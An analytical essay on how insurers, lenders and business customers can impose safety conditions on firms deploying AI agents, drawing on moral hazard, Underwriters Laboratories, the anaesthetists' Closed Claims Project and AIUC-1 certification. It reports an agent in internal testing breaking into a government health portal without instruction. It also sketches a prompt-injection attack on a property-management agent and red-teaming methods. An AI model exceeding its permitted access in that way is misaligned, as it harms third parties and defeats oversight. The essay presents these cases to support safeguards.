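# Lenders, insurers and business counterparties as private regulators of autonomous AI agents

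## How insurers, lenders and customers can set conditions on firms that run AI agents

Insurers, lenders and business customers can act as private regulators of firms that run AI agents by setting and enforcing rules of conduct through contracts. Because a firm needs insurance, credit and buyers, those who provide them can ask to see safeguards before signing, without waiting for legislation. But a firm that dislikes the terms can look for another insurer, lender or customer with looser ones.

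An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in the world from general instructions, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, a system that reads a customer's complaint, decides that the customer deserves a refund and sends the money is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts a reply is not. The deployer is the firm that runs agents in its business, while the developer builds the underlying model. A control is a safeguard meant to prevent or limit harm, such as restricted permissions, human approval of large payments, logging, or a tested way to stop the agent.

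### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website, though nobody had told it to. OpenAI explained in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that it was running the agent internally for training and evaluation.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the fullest chronology, drawing on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for health-spending figures, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and left a small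 test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public, where the message sat for about a day and a half before anyone noticed it. (The Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but OpenAI and the parliamentary documents both put it in June.)

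The victim is the first to bear a loss like this. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said the portal had closed and its data had moved to more secure systems, ABC News reported. Security staff spent days confirming and repairing the flaw. By November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was describing the direct implications as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

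In principle the victim can try to pass the cost back. The actuary James Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. But somebody still has to prove a loss and pursue it. A private company in the same position would probably turn first to its own cyber insurance, where the policy's wording matters a good deal. In *Medicare AI breach tests how cyber wordings define unauthorised access*, Wood (2026) reported the view of the cyber lead at Lockton, an insurance broker, that the test is whether anyone had authorised the access, whatever the machine intended. By that test, the Medicare breach looks like an easy case. But some policies cover only deliberate conduct, as Libatique (2026) noted in *When an AI does the hacking, does your client's cyber policy respond?*, and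 under one of those an insurer could argue that no person had acted deliberately.

Services Australia was badly placed to demand safeguards beforehand because the agent came in through a public interface, and a website owner doesn't negotiate terms with each visitor. OpenAI's insurers, any lenders and its larger customers did have leverage. OpenAI reportedly has access to about $300 million of insurance cover, a figure that appears in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. An insurer providing part of that cover could have asked whether agents in internal test runs can reach the open internet, and how soon a person reviews what they did there. It would have had to ask about test runs specifically, because accurate answers about OpenAI's commercial products would have described safeguards that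 this agent did not have.

OpenAI is also an unusual case because it both built and ran the agent. Most firms that insurers, lenders and customers deal with rent a model that someone else built, and they can change its permissions and supervision but not its training.

### Four levers

Insurers, lenders and customers can all refuse to deal with a firm, set the price, impose conditions, and monitor and enforce compliance. They differ in how well each method works for them.

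Refusal is the bluntest option. An insurer can decline the risk, or keep the client but add an exclusion, which is policy wording that removes losses caused by agents from cover. A lender can decline to lend, and a customer can choose another supplier. How much this hurts the deployer depends almost entirely on whether it can find another insurer, lender or customer.

A price, whether a premium, an interest rate or the amount a customer will pay, improves safety only if it depends on the controls a firm places on its agents. An insurer that takes 15% off the premium when a client limits what its agents can spend gives that client a reason to set the limit. A flat surcharge on every client that uses agents only encourages clients to use fewer agents or not disclose them.

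An underwriter, who decides whether an insurer takes on a risk, at what price and on what terms, can refuse to start cover until the firm requires a person to approve every payment above some amount. According to CSIS, underwriters at the insurer Beazley already ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of coverage. Lenders write similar demands into loan agreements as covenants, which are the borrower's promises about its conduct while the loan runs, and customers can put them in supply contracts.

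Insurers, lenders and customers need to monitor and enforce their conditions because a deployer can easily change an agent after signing. If an engineer widens an agent's permissions in March, the underwriter's assessment from January is out of date. Monitoring might mean access to logs, a repeat test or a duty to report incidents. If the deployer breaches a condition, the insurer can contest a claim, the lender can demand early repayment, or the customer can end the contract. A lender has most of its power before it hands over the money, whereas a customer that pays monthly can withhold the next payment.

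Deployers accept these conditions because refusing them is often worse. According to CSIS, when a class of risk in American industry stops being profitable on existing terms, insurers have repeatedly narrowed cover, raised premiums or imposed conditions, and firms have complied because a modern business can rarely operate uninsured. That seems right for a hospital supplier or a builder, but less obviously so for a small software firm whose customers have never asked to see an insurance policy.

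### What each party stands to lose

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) divides insurance claims into those for a policyholder's own losses, as when an agent damages the firm's data or systems, and those for its liability to a business partner, customer or member of the public who sues. (The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though the report's contributors also include academics and staff of AI developers.) Li gives hypothetical examples that would fall under different policies. An agent that leaks its login credentials while calling an outside service causes a cyber loss, while one that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant causes a professional liability loss. In either case the insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so harm beyond that costs it nothing more. CSIS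 puts the highest limits for the specialist AI products now on sale at $25 million to $50 million per client.

A lender can lose the unpaid balance of its loan, so it cares about an agent's mistakes when they are large enough to threaten repayment. A bank that holds a valuable warehouse as collateral can ignore many smaller mistakes. Lenders do have one reason to be more cautious than shareholders, because if a risky use of agents doubles the firm's profits, the shareholders collect the gain and the bank still receives only its interest.

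The customer may lose the most from everyday failures. If a supplier's agent deletes records or sends out wrong orders, the customer's own work stops. The customer can also be held legally liable. In July 2024 a California court let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. In Li's reading, both Workday and an employer that uses the tool could be directly liable for discriminatory hiring decisions. The tool was a screening algorithm, not an agent in the sense above, but an employer that hands hiring to an agent would face at least as much legal risk.

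Insurers, lenders and customers lose money from harm to outsiders only when it reaches them as a claim, a default or a lost contract. In an invented example, human approval of an agent's payments costs a deployer $300,000 a year and prevents an average of $1 million a year in harm to outsiders, so the control is plainly worth having. But if only a fifth of that harm would become claims that the insurer pays, the control saves the insurer $200,000 a year, and the insurer can't offer a premium discount that covers the $300,000 cost without losing money. It could still insist on the control, but a rival that didn't would look cheaper to the client.

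How much of the harm leads to legal claims depends on the victims and the evidence. When many people each lose a small amount, they rarely sue. Li adds that agents leave sparse audit trails and don't behave the same way twice, so even determined victims may struggle to prove what happened. CSIS, which generally wants insurers to do more, concedes that they are not democratically accountable and need not consider public interests beyond their loss ratios (claims paid as a share of premiums earned).

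Governments can give lenders more reason to care about the harm a borrower causes by making that harm more expensive for the borrower, since a large fine leaves it with less money to repay its loans. Australia's response to the Medicare breach suggests it may do this. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for an official review include the question of whether existing liabilities and penalties are sufficient. In November the government announced plans for a regulator with power to enforce significant penalties. Information Age reported that the review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a harmful model and fail to take reasonable steps against the harm.

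### Moral hazard, adverse selection and judgment-proof firms

Moral hazard is the reduced incentive to take care when someone else will pay for the loss. A shop that is fully insured against mistakes by the AI agent that issues its refunds has less reason to pay a clerk to check the large ones. Insurance can therefore make agents more dangerous, though it can also make them safer, and economists have tried to model which effect is larger.

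Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier firms to seek cover that is not priced for their risk. If an insurer charges every firm the same premium, it will be a bargain for a firm whose agents can move money unsupervised but too expensive for a firm whose agents only sort mail. The insurer ends up with riskier clients and raises the premium, which causes more of the safer firms to leave.

Both problems get worse when the insurer can't see what it is covering. CSIS calls this the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI, since insurers can't observe which models their clients run, what they use them for, or whether the controls those clients claim to have are real. Some evidence suggests that underwriters are too relaxed about this. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk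 adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap between the two numbers is suggestive at best.

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. If a start-up with $1 million in the bank runs an agent that could do $50 million of damage to a client's systems, a lawsuit could recover only the $1 million, so the threat of one gives the start-up too little reason to prevent the damage.

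### How one party's demand leads to another's

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for judgment-proof firms. The start-up may not care about the other $49 million, but an insurer that would have to pay it will charge for the risk or ask for controls that reduce it. Someone has to make the start-up buy the policy, and a customer or lender can do this. CSIS observes that business customers routinely refuse suppliers that cannot prove they have the relevant cover.

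Oil shipping shows how powerful an insurer's refusal can be when business counterparties require insurance. Nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to be insured against spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to deny that insurance to tankers carrying Iranian crude. According to CSIS, those ships could no longer unload, so their owners stopped taking Iranian cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply. Neither the terminals' rule nor the insurers' refusal would have had this effect alone. Government sanctions caused that refusal, however, whereas insurers that ask about AI agents have no such government backing.

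A hospital group might ask a billing company that runs AI agents for proof of $10 million in liability cover. The billing company would apply to an insurer, which might offer the cover on condition that a person approves any change of more than $500 to a patient's account. The hospital would then get a safeguard it did not have to design or even understand. A bank that requires its borrowers to stay insured can have the same effect.

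Requiring a supplier to have insurance works only if the insurer has considered the risks of agents. Trout and colleagues report that most agent risk currently falls under what insurers call silent coverage, meaning that the policy neither names the risk nor excludes it. The billing company could satisfy the hospital with an old policy whose underwriter never asked about AI or, if the hospital doesn't read the wording, with a newer one that excludes AI losses altogether. A customer that knows its supplier is insured may also check the supplier less carefully, which is moral hazard again, this time affecting the customer rather than the insured firm.

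### How quickly agents are spreading and improving

Business spending on the most advanced AI models grew by more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. Agents account for only part of that. Surveys specifically about agents are older and provide weaker evidence. Li cites a 2025 survey of 900 executives by the consultancy Protiviti, which projected that more than 68% of organisations would have autonomous or semi-autonomous agents in their core operations by 2026.

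AI agents' abilities have grown faster than most contracts can keep up with. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues wrote that the length of task agents can complete on their own was doubling roughly every four months. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. By this measure, models could do tasks of about an hour in March 2025. Public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder task set.

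Insurance policies commonly run for a year. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that agents available to a deployer can handle could grow about tenfold between the underwriter's initial assessment and the policy's renewal.

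## The case that insurers can make AI agents safer

The case for using insurers to make AI agents safer starts from *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), in which the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurance often reduces moral hazard, although economists usually expect it to create moral hazard. They argued that insurers already regulate how people drive, build houses and run factories, and sometimes do it better than government agencies.

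### Why an insurer would want fewer accidents

In a shorter version of their argument for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Ben-Shahar and Logue gave two reasons why an insurer would want its own clients to have fewer accidents, even though nobody would buy insurance if accidents never happened. First, making clients safer lets the insurer attract them with lower premiums. Suppose a safeguard costs a client $1,000 a year and cuts the client's expected claims by $3,000. If the insurer requires the safeguard and lowers the premium by $2,000, both sides are $1,000 better off. Second, once a client has paid for the year, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss the client avoids.

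Insurers also tend to know more than their clients about which safeguards are worth buying. A clinic knows whether its billing agent can issue refunds without approval, but not how often such refunds go wrong at other clinics. An insurer that has handled claims from a hundred such clinics can estimate what an approval step is worth. Because it covers many clients, it also has a reason to encourage safeguards that benefit others besides the buyer. Ben-Shahar and Logue's example is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so too few owners buy one on their own. Insurers often took 20% off the premium for drivers who installed one.

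An insurer can quote one price with a safeguard and another without it and let the client choose, whereas government agencies usually set one standard for everyone. Unlike an insurer, an agency also doesn't pay for the accidents that result when it sets a bad standard. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that pricing based on risk works. When insurers tied workers' compensation premiums to each employer's injury record, workplaces became safer, especially at larger firms.

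The argument that insurers improve safety doesn't extend to every insurer. Health insurers pay for many of the injuries that faulty products cause, but they do almost nothing to prevent them, because they don't know which products their members use. The manufacturer's liability insurer asks how the company designs and inspects the product. An insurer with silent coverage of AI agents is in roughly the health insurer's position, since it may have to pay for an agent's mistakes without knowing which of its clients run agents. The argument can therefore apply only to insurers that have started asking clients about their agents.

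### Where insurance has room to reduce harm

Supporters of this idea have collected cases in which insurers made their clients safer, and critics have collected counterexamples. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tried to work out why insurers succeed in some cases and fail in others. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, but AIUC did not fund the article.

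Trout begins by imagining a world in which every firm is uninsured, rational, fully informed and rich enough to pay for any harm it is liable for. Such a firm would keep spending on safety until another dollar prevented less than a dollar of harm. Insurers couldn't improve on that, and could easily make it worse through moral hazard. So insurance can reduce harm only where something else, which Trout calls a background distortion, has already made firms too careless.

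Judgment-proofness is the standard example, and he adds several others. Safety research costs money up front and rivals can copy the results, so firms in a competitive industry tend to do too little of it. A firm close to bankruptcy worries more about this year's sales than about a lawsuit that may never come. An industry that expects a government rescue has less to fear from a disaster. Managers rarely stay long enough to answer for an accident that happens once in thirty years. People also often treat a very small probability as zero.

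The larger these distortions are, the more an insurer could improve matters, but only if its loss prevention outweighs the moral hazard that comes with the policy. The difference between the two is the net regulatory effect, which can be negative.

Trout expects insurance to have a larger effect when the victims are outsiders than when they are the firm's customers. If a shop's AI agent keeps sending the wrong goods, customers leave, so the shop has a reason to fix the agent even if nobody sues, and insurance makes less difference, good or bad. But the owner of a website that somebody else's agent breaks into, as in the Medicare case, isn't a customer who can leave. The threat of liability is then the firm's main reason to be careful, so an insurer that takes over the liability can have a much larger influence, good or bad.

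Trout expects the most from insurance against catastrophes, meaning rare accidents that cost more than $100 million. Firms are less likely to be able to pay for these, and few managers have seen one. Insurers have blind spots too, but their regulators make them consider rare disasters. In the European Union, for instance, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive the coming year with 99.5% probability. In studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites, cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm, while cover for frequent, small releases sometimes made polluters less careful or helped only weakly.

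This claim is mostly about developers, so it is narrower than "insurance will make AI agents safer". Trout applies his framework to the companies that build the most advanced models. He sketches two possible laws and thinks the worse one, which would make a wide range of developers and deployers insure against many small and frequent harms, would do little good. His argument is therefore close to its weakest for a retailer whose agent occasionally refunds the wrong customer.

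Deployers' incentives are more likely to be distorted by being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages they owe, because many deployers are far smaller than the largest developers. Trout doubts that a $20 billion liability would leave Microsoft or Alphabet unable to pay.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a firm with $4 million in assets runs an agent that may cause a $10 million loss to outsiders. The probability of that loss is 5% a year without a particular safety control and 3% with it. The control costs $120,000 a year and reduces the expected harm by 2% of $10 million, or $200,000 a year, so it is worth buying.

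The firm won't buy the $120,000 control on its own. It can lose only its $4 million, so the control is worth 2% of that, or $80,000, to its owners. If the firm must hold full cover and the insurer bases the premium on its controls, adding the control cuts the premium from $500,000 to $300,000. (These premiums leave out the insurer's costs and profit.) The firm then saves $200,000 by spending $120,000. If the insurer charges $500,000 regardless, the control saves the firm nothing.

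| | Expected yearly cost without the control | Expected yearly cost with the control | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $200,000 | $240,000 | No |
| Full cover, premium based on controls | $500,000 | $420,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, same premium for everyone | $500,000 | $620,000 | No |

Both required cover and risk-based pricing are needed. The firm would not choose the middle row, since going uninsured costs it an expected $200,000 a year and the cheapest insured option costs $420,000. A legislature, a customer or a lender would have to require it. Most people can't get a mortgage without first insuring the house, as *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue 2015) pointed out, and the lender sets that condition.

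Required cover without risk-based pricing can be worse than no insurance. If the control cost only $60,000, the uninsured firm would buy it, because it saves the owners $80,000. Under the flat premium it still saves them nothing, so they would drop it. A customer who demands proof of insurance without asking how the insurer sets the premium could accidentally create this moral hazard.

The discount doesn't have to be exact, since anything above $120,000 makes the control worth buying. But suppose that only half of the firms that claim to have the control have it working, and the insurer can't tell which. The average risk among those firms is 4%, so the insurer can take only $100,000 off the premium without losing money. That is too little to make the control worth buying, but firms that falsely claim to have it still get the discount.

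The discount would also be too small if only half of outsiders' losses came back to the insurer as claims.

### What decides how much insurers achieve

Trout names four factors that determine how fully insurers realise their potential to improve safety: the type of policyholder, the type of risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the insurance market.

Insurers give the most attention to large commercial policyholders, because inspecting one big firm costs less than inspecting a thousand small ones with the same total cover. Large firms also keep better records. Policyholders' willingness to be monitored matters too. Trout cites an American study in which drivers could let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who did became 30% safer still. Some deployers might also become safer if they let an insurer see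 their agents' logs, though those that most need monitoring would presumably be the least likely to agree.

Liability insurers can reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout concedes that some have done so by helping clients hide damaging information, which he calls the most severe failure of regulation by insurance. He thinks clear and strict liability would help, because a firm that is liable whether or not it was careless gains less from arguing about carelessness. Insurers also struggle with harms that take decades to appear, such as asbestos disease, and with technology that changes faster than their loss data. The worst mistakes of AI agents may come to light quickly, but the problem of fast-changing technology fully applies to them.

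People in the industry told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. The specialist AI policies that CSIS described have limits of at most $50 million.

Trout prefers specialist insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders). A specialist can afford to employ people who understand the technology. A mutual's owners benefit directly when claims fall, and they have reason to monitor one another.

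Trout partly disagrees with Ben-Shahar and Logue, who believe that competition drives insurers to find better safeguards. If one insurer pays for research that makes its clients safer, he argues, a rival that paid for none can offer those clients a cheaper policy. Insurers entering a new market may also deliberately charge too little, to win clients and gather loss data. He therefore expects an insurer with little competition to do more to prevent losses. That seems right for research, which is expensive and easy to copy, but less obviously so for a simple condition such as human approval of large payments, which an insurer can write into a policy at almost no cost.

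Trout accepts that insurers will find it hard to price the technical risk of a particular AI company, but they can still set premiums by cruder measures, such as the size of the business and its sector. Such premiums make risky activity more expensive, so a firm may do less of it, though they don't reward the firm for adding a control. An insurer can also make the control a condition of cover instead of offering a discount for it, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). In the worked example, a firm that had to hold cover and could get it only with the control would have to buy the control, whatever the premium.

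### Insurers or licensed verifiers?

All of this requires someone to judge the controls correctly. Weil (2026) argued in July, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, that an insurer with its own money at stake will judge better than an auditor the developer chose. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, was responding to proposals for independent verification organisations. Under these proposals, the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private bodies to check for them, and each developer typically picks and pays one. Connecticut enacted a law this spring that sets up a pilot with up to five such bodies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire them.

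Weil worries that developers will shop around for the most lenient verifier. He compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could choose which agency rated them, and the agencies were under pressure to be generous. An insurer also has to please its client, whom it loses if it overestimates the risk, but it has to pay the claims if it underestimates the risk. It could hire the same experts a verifier would, or hire the verifier itself, which would then answer to a company that loses money when the verifier is wrong.

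Those who favour licensed verifiers reply that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that grades too easily. They also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which people trust even though manufacturers pay it to test their products. Weil answers that a regulator would need expertise to spot a lenient verifier, and that the reason for using private verifiers was that regulators lack it. This is a good point, but he probably overstates it, because catching a careless verifier is easier than writing the safety rules. A regulator could retest a sample of the systems that each verifier passed, or compare how many serious incidents each verifier's clients later had.

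The insurer's incentive to price accurately is also weak when failures are rare. If a failure happens about once in twenty years, an insurer that charges half the right price will look successful for most of that time, and the underwriter responsible may have left before the claim arrives. Weil says his argument doesn't work for the most extreme risks. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer and leave it unable to pay all the damages, so it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For those risks, he wants public oversight to continue and insurers to be required to disclose their assessments.

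Weil's argument is therefore strongest for losses that happen often enough for insurers to suffer from bad estimates, while Trout expects the greatest benefit from insuring rare and very large losses. Both arguments apply to losses that the insurer can afford but the firm cannot, and that are likely enough for the insurer to take seriously. The $10 million loss in the example, which has a 5% chance of happening each year, meets these conditions.

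The two camps differ little in practice. Fathom, a non-profit, drafted model legislation for licensed verifiers, and one of its staff is listed with Weil as a co-author of the July report on insuring agents by Trout and colleagues, though not every co-author endorses everything in it. For deployers, the disagreement is mostly about whether a customer should trust a certificate that its supplier paid for or ask for a policy from an insurer that has checked the supplier's controls.

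### Underwriters Laboratories

Almost everyone who makes this case mentions Underwriters Laboratories (UL). *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion piece by Trout and two founders of AIUC, Dattani and Kvist, describes UL as a laboratory that insurers funded to research the fire hazards of electricity, set standards and certify products.

The fullest account is *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' own authorised history. In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair, where builders had run miles of untested wiring through halls of plaster and jute. The fair's director, Daniel Burnham, strengthened the fire service and the water supply and tightened inspections. The insurers brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to examine the wiring, and agreed to insure the fair partly because of his work.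 According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the fair ran without a major electrical fire. However, twelve firemen died in a blaze in the cold storage building, where a badly designed smokestack collapsed.

Merrill founded his laboratory in 1894 with backing from fire insurers and some makers of electrical equipment. In 1895 it carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. By 1916 a test took a month on average, and about half the products failed. The laboratory sent favourable results to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins, which gave manufacturers a good reason to want one. Merrill recalled that after an early report criticised some of the standard sprinklers, their makers visited him and began making the improvements it indicated. From 1906 UL also labelled individual products, and its inspectors visited factories to check that the products made there matched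 those the laboratory had tested.

Insurers' demands seem to have changed products, but it is much harder to say how many fires they prevented. UL was issuing 50 million labels a month by 1923, up from 50 million a year in 1915, but label counts don't measure fires prevented. Over the same period, cities adopted electrical codes, builders used more fire-resistant materials and engineers learned more about electricity. UL's own effect is even harder to isolate because it contributed to some of these changes, as when the National Fire Protection Association used its test results in writing codes.

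UL's history doesn't settle the argument about verifiers either, since it could be evidence for insurer control, manufacturer payment, or a mixture of the two. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to the insurers who paid for its mistakes, and that manufacturers' fees do little harm today because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn. But manufacturers backed the laboratory from the beginning, and in its first decades they paid for their tests whether or not their products passed. In 1917 UL separated financially from the insurers' association and relied on those fees, but prominent underwriters still sat on the councils that reviewed its findings, and a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired its board from 1921 to 1938.

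Fire insurers also had a simpler incentive than insurers of AI agents will have. When an insured building burned down, the insurer paid the owner's claim without anyone having to sue. Much of the harm from agents will fall on outsiders, who have to prove their case before the insurer pays. An agent, unlike a lamp, can also change after it passes a test.

Admirers of UL's early work tend to leave out that UL, along with other fire experts, helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos resists fire very well, and the authorised history maintains that it saved many lives, but it also killed people who inhaled it. Fire insurers had a strong reason to prevent the losses they paid for, and much less reason to look for harms to other people.

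### The anaesthetists' Closed Claims Project

The other favourite precedent comes from medicine. In the early 1980s, about two in every 10,000 American patients who had an anaesthetic died, often because doctors had no reliable way to measure their breathing or pulse, according to Medical Economics. Anaesthetists' malpractice premiums were rising steeply. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) describes the reasoning that if the profession could find out what caused the largest losses and prevent them, premiums should fall.

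The American Society of Anesthesiologists and the University of Washington started the project in 1984. Anaesthetists read insurers' files on closed malpractice claims and wrote up the sequence of events in each case, looking for patterns in the injuries and ways to prevent them. Serious accidents were too rare for any one hospital to learn much from its own, but insurers had files from many hospitals. Most insurers hesitated to share their files at first, citing patients' privacy.

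Some insurers also changed their prices. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* describes a mutual in Alabama that covered about 90% of the state's anaesthetists outside the university hospital. It took 20% off the premium for those who agreed to use two monitoring devices and to document their use. One device measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and the other measures the carbon dioxide in their breath. This arrangement is very close to the middle row of the worked example.

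The same article describes an insurer in Colorado that issued safety guidelines without requiring doctors to follow them or offering a discount for doing so. Claims against its anaesthetists fell, which the insurer credited to the guidelines, and it cut their premiums. If the insurer was right, good information can be enough when the people receiving it already want to avoid the harm, as most doctors do. A company whose agent might hurt strangers may need more persuasion.

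Trout and colleagues say that the project's findings helped to reduce deaths sharply and make insurance more widely available. "Helped" seems fair. Anaesthesia did become much safer, and the improvement appears to have continued. *Anesthesiology Continues to Improve Patient Safety* (APSF, 2021) reports that the yearly number of claims per 100 anaesthetists fell from 4.9 to 3.2 between 2010 and 2019, the largest drop in any specialty. But the monitoring devices would probably have spread to some extent without insurers, because they let doctors detect trouble in time to act. Claims can also fall because patients find it harder to sue. And a collection of claims shows how things went wrong, but it can't by itself give an accident rate because it doesn't include the number of operations that went well.

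The anaesthetists ran the project, while insurers supplied the files and, through their premiums, much of the motive. Insurers could supply both for AI agents, and Trout and colleagues want them to build a shared database of incidents. It is less clear who would do the work the anaesthetists did. The firms that run agents do not belong to a single profession with its own society and common procedures, and the model that caused a claim may no longer be in use by the time the claim closes.

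## What insurers check before covering AI agents

To charge careful deployers less, an insurer has to find out which ones are careful. In 2026 most insurers still rely mainly on a form that the client fills in once a year, while a few specialists test the agents. Trout and colleagues want the whole industry to go further. Their report sets out an eight-part scheme, much of it still a proposal, that covers pooled incident data, research on accumulation risk (the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once), standards, policy wording, client selection, pricing, monitoring and claims handling.

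This section uses a hypothetical insurance application to show how far each step has developed. A firm that manages 4,000 rented flats uses an AI agent to read tenants' emails about repairs, look up their leases, book plumbers and electricians, and pay the invoices. The firm wants $5 million of cover in case the agent harms tenants or contractors, or loses the firm's own money.

### The proposal form

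A firm seeking cover first fills in an application, known in the trade as a proposal form. Insurers usually ask about revenue, sector and customers, and for cyber cover they also ask about security measures such as backups. Beazley adds questions about AI governance.

Insurers have no common form for assessing AI agents. Trout and colleagues want industry bodies such as the Lloyd's Market Association to write one. They suggest including questions about whether the agent deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much people oversee it, how open-ended its work is, and whether it works with other agents. They think some of the most useful answers are about who is responsible for AI risk, what that person has the power to do, and whether that person can explain the agent's main safeguards.

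They expect a competent manager to know the "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three risky permissions: to read material from untrusted sources, to see private data, and to contact outsiders or make important changes. The flats agent has all three. A fraudster could pose as a tenant and send an email with hidden instructions to pay a fake plumber or reveal a neighbour's bank details, an attack known as prompt injection. The firm could comply by having staff approve every payment and every message to an outsider, though this would remove much of the point of having an agent.

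The answers on a form describe one day in the year, and firms often get them wrong, through misunderstanding or dishonesty. Yes-or-no questions are also too easy to satisfy. Trout and colleagues compare them to asking whether a car has brakes instead of how quickly it stops. The flats firm could truthfully answer that it has a defence against prompt injection even if it had installed only one weak filter.

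### Permissions and safeguards

A thorough underwriter would next ask to see the agent's access settings, logs, test results and incident plans, along with evidence that the firm can return to an earlier version. The best public guide to what a specialist checks is AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. AIUC reproduces the standard's requirements and controls in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC divides the controls into things a company "should" do and things it "may" do, and makes some whole requirements optional.

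| Evidence | What the flats firm might show | Status in AIUC-1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege access | The agent can open only the lease of the tenant it is dealing with | Core |
| Limits on actions | A list of permitted tools, and caps on the number and size of payments | Core |
| Human approval of sensitive actions | A manager releases any payment above $1,000 | Optional |
| Logs | A record of the agent's inputs, actions and outputs | Core, though tamper-proofing is optional |
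| Rollback | Staff can undo the agent's changes | No such control |
| Stop function | Someone can halt the agent in the middle of a task | Optional |
| Incident plan | A named person in charge, and steps for notifying customers and fixing the fault | Core |

Surprisingly, human approval and a stop function are optional. In the same document, AIUC recommends that staff at financial institutions be able to pause an agent or put it into a safe state, and that someone test whether this works. AIUC could reply that its incident plans already mention freezing the system, and that a firm can limit losses in other ways. For example, a tight cap on payments may protect the flats firm about as well as a manager who approves them. But a cap doesn't help if the agent deletes the tenancy records. The firm would need to require approval before deletions or have a way to restore the records. An insurer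 relying on the certificate would have to ask about both separately.

AIUC also warns against treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence, because that reasoning may not match the steps the agent took. It prefers records of what inputs the agent received, which tools it used, whose permissions it had, who approved the action and what happened afterwards.

### Testing the agent

Cyber insurers already use automated scans that examine an applicant's internet-facing systems from outside in a few minutes. A scan may find an outdated server, but it won't show whether someone could persuade an agent to pay a false invoice. Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of test that could give an underwriter more information.

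Benchmarks give every model the same questions, so they are good for comparing models but reveal little about one firm's agent. In a performance evaluation, testers would give the flats agent thousands of realistic repair requests and count its mistakes. In red teaming, they would try to trick it, preferably over long conversations, since an agent that refuses a bad request the first time may comply by the tenth. In chaos testing, they would break something on purpose. They might corrupt the list of contractors to see whether the agent stops or carries on paying.

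A few specialist insurers pay for performance evaluations and red teaming. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to earn AIUC-1 certification. Trout and colleagues concede that such hands-on underwriting is too burdensome for many customers, but they expect automation to make it cheaper. A firm with 4,000 flats is probably one of those customers.

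### How AIUC-1 certification leads to cover

AIUC-1 currently has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. AIUC revises the standard every quarter. An external auditor accredited by AIUC checks the company's controls. BSI offers such an audit on its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page, and Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC itself runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. The tests are repeated at least every three months and the audit every year.

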